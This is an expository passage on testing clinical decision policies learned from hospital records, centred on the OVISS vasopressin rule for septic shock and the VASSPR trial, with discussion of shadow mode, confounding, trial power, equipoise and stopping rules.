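Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a common test case for policies learned from hospital records. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it and may then add vasopressin, but they disagree about when to add it.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this decision from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, the rule uses the patient's recorded condition to recommend whether to start vasopressin. Across three other datasets with 10,217 patients in total, it recommended the drug for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared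 with 0.37 for clinicians). Patients whose care was closer to the rule's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The researchers acknowledged that hidden confounding could bias their results and checked for it in several ways. In one check, they replaced the outcome with whether a death fell in an odd or even block of time, which vasopressin should not affect. An apparent effect would have suggested bias. But sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd block than in an even one, so the check would probably miss confounding by severity of illness, the most obvious threat.

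Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the data omitted important influences on treatment and survival, such as antibiotics, culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. The study's E-value was 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin use and death, with a risk ratio of 1.46 for each, could explain the whole result. Murray and colleagues also considered the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. A previous analysis of randomised trials had found a relative risk of death of 0.95 with vasopressin-type drugs, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04.

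Some readers nevertheless interpreted the association as causal. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, a commentator said the study shows "that outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier".

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a randomised trial of a closely related question that began enrolling patients in February 2024, more than a year before OVISS appeared. The trial compared two strategies at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. One recommended vasopressin when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other when it reached 0.4. Each hospital started with a randomly chosen strategy and switched every month, so that differences between hospitals and seasons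 would largely cancel out.

The hospitals built the current strategy into their electronic orders, and nurses started the drug when a patient reached the threshold. Clinicians could still depart from the strategy for individual patients. The trial therefore measured the effect of adopting a guideline, including any non-compliance, rather than the effect of starting vasopressin at exactly 0.1 or 0.4.

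The planners also had to allow for patients whom neither strategy would affect. They expected 2,050 patients, of whom 1,445 would need a dose of at least 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, they needed overall mortality to fall by 5.4 percentage points, from 33.0% to 27.6%, which is about 7.7 points among the patients whose treatment could differ. Comparing whole policies in the clinic takes 840 patients per arm instead of 303 for the same reason, since patients whose treatment would not differ dilute the effect.

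The trial included 3,959 patients. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar under both strategies over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the earlier start. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes.

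These results weaken the case for the OVISS rule but do not refute it. The trial's thresholds were further apart than the median doses in OVISS, so the trial should have had a good chance of showing a general benefit from starting earlier. If mortality is about 40%, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to about five fewer deaths per 100 patients, or about 3.5 after allowing for unaffected patients. Under the planners' assumptions, the trial had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a difference that large. However, the OVISS rule also used organ function, lactate and other measurements to decide who should get the drug, and VASSPR did not test that selection. A hospital that wants to use the rule would need to randomise cases where its clinicians disagree with the rule.

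A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic is testing part of the system needed for such a trial. According to *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, software in the hospital's electronic records will randomise about 300 patients to start vasopressin early or at the standard time. The pilot mainly aims to show that the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses.

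### Other tests in intensive care

The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, learned from hospital records to recommend treatment doses for sepsis. Imperial BRC (2018) named a trial in British hospitals as the next step. According to a registry summary from Syfrah, the system first ran in "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations for batches of patient data. A second study would put it at the bedside in four intensive care units. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes this as a feasibility study of 64 patients, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The registry entry reproduced in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

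Shadow mode can reveal dangerous recommendations and technical faults without risk to patients. It can also measure how often the system and clinicians disagree, which is useful for planning a trial. But nobody follows the system's advice, so shadow mode provides no outcomes for the system's recommended actions when they differ from the clinicians' choices.

Researchers developed VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, on 3,002 patients and tested it on the records of two other groups (Nonalgorithmic, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?*, 2026). Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in a group of 283, and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at another hospital. Researchers did not assign anyone to care guided by VentPilot in either comparison, so patients who were easier to treat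 may both have received the recommended settings and come off the ventilator sooner.

*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reviews studies of starting drugs that raise blood pressure before patients have received all their intravenous fluids. Observational studies disagreed with each other, which the review attributes mainly to differences in severity and inconsistent definitions of "early". Two adequately powered trials found no improvement in survival. According to St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, the ARISE FLUIDS trial randomised 1,000 patients to less fluid with earlier drugs or more fluid with later ones. A clinician's comment on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal notes that mortality at 90 days did not differ between the groups.

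A randomised trial also has to measure the outcome that matters for deployment. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a study of 66 physicians and 301 patients that randomised physicians to receive feedback from a language model on their sepsis care. The study was designed to test whether the feedback improved compliance with a treatment protocol. Better compliance would justify deploying the model to benefit patients only if other evidence showed that the protocol helps them.

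### Ethics and stopping rules

The usual ethical basis for a trial is *equipoise*, meaning that informed people are uncertain which option is better. A value interval that includes zero is one way to document this uncertainty. In VASSPR, both strategies fell within the range of existing practice, so patients received only treatments that some hospital would otherwise have given.

Randomising only disagreements raises a harder problem, because every patient newly given the drug has a clinician who decided against it. Before randomisation, the clinic can let clinicians exclude any patient they believe the drug would harm. Suppose that, of every 10,000 patients, clinicians would leave 6,000 untreated and exclude 1,000 of those. The trial then evaluates the policy "treat everyone except those the clinicians exclude". It provides no evidence for treating the excluded patients.

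The clinic also needs to compare the risks of a trial with the risks of acting without one. In World B, giving the drug to 303 trial patients would mean about 61 fewer recoveries, whereas treating everyone would mean 1,200 fewer in the first year. In World A, leaving 303 control patients untreated would mean about 30 fewer recoveries, whereas continuing current practice would mean 600 fewer a year. Whatever the totals, each patient in the trial may reasonably expect an explanation from the clinic, the right to refuse, and protection if early results are bad.

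Large trials appoint an independent monitoring board for that protection. VASSPR's board reviewed safety every six months and conducted one formal interim analysis of efficacy, in January 2025, then recommended continuing the trial. It used the Haybittle–Peto rule, which typically stops a trial early only if the difference is at least three standard errors. Such a strict limit leaves the error rate of the final test almost unchanged.

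Suppose the clinic checks its own trial halfway, after about 150 patients per arm. In World B, the three-standard-error rule would stop the trial for harm about 74% of the time, and a two-standard-error limit would do so about 95% of the time. If the drug had no effect, the looser limit would stop the trial unnecessarily about 2% of the time. Many people would accept that risk, because a mistaken stop leaves patients with the care they would have had anyway. The clinic should keep the stricter limit for benefit, since an early stop in favour of the candidate would lead to full deployment.

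If the clinic checks the results after every patient, it needs limits designed for this, such as confidence sequences. It should choose the schedule and limits before the trial starts, for the same reason it fixes Γ and the margin in advance.

### When no trial is feasible

Some organisations see too few cases to run a trial alone. A clinic that sees 50 patients a year would need about 20 years to complete the trial with 303 patients per arm. Several clinics could share a trial if their patients and ways of giving the drug are similar enough for the combined result to apply to each clinic. Random assignment can also be illegal or expose people to a known harm.

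*Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026) says that researchers in this position often assume hidden confounding is negligible for their question. It calls that assumption frequently implausible and points to observational estimates that randomised trials later contradicted.

An organisation has better options, though each requires an assumption that a trial would not. It can interview decision-makers with the matched-pair method and record the reasons they give. It can look for accidental randomness, such as a rota that assigns patients to clinicians with different habits or a temporary shortage of the drug. It can also use results from an existing trial on similar patients to rule out values of Γ that are too low.

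A hospital that cannot withhold a drug may still be able to randomise something less contentious, such as a reminder, the default option on an order form, or the order in which wards receive a new system. These designs need more patients and may leave the candidate policy's value uncertain, but they evaluate a change that the hospital could make. A reminder that raises recovery by two percentage points is worth adopting even if the hospital never learns the value of "treat everyone".
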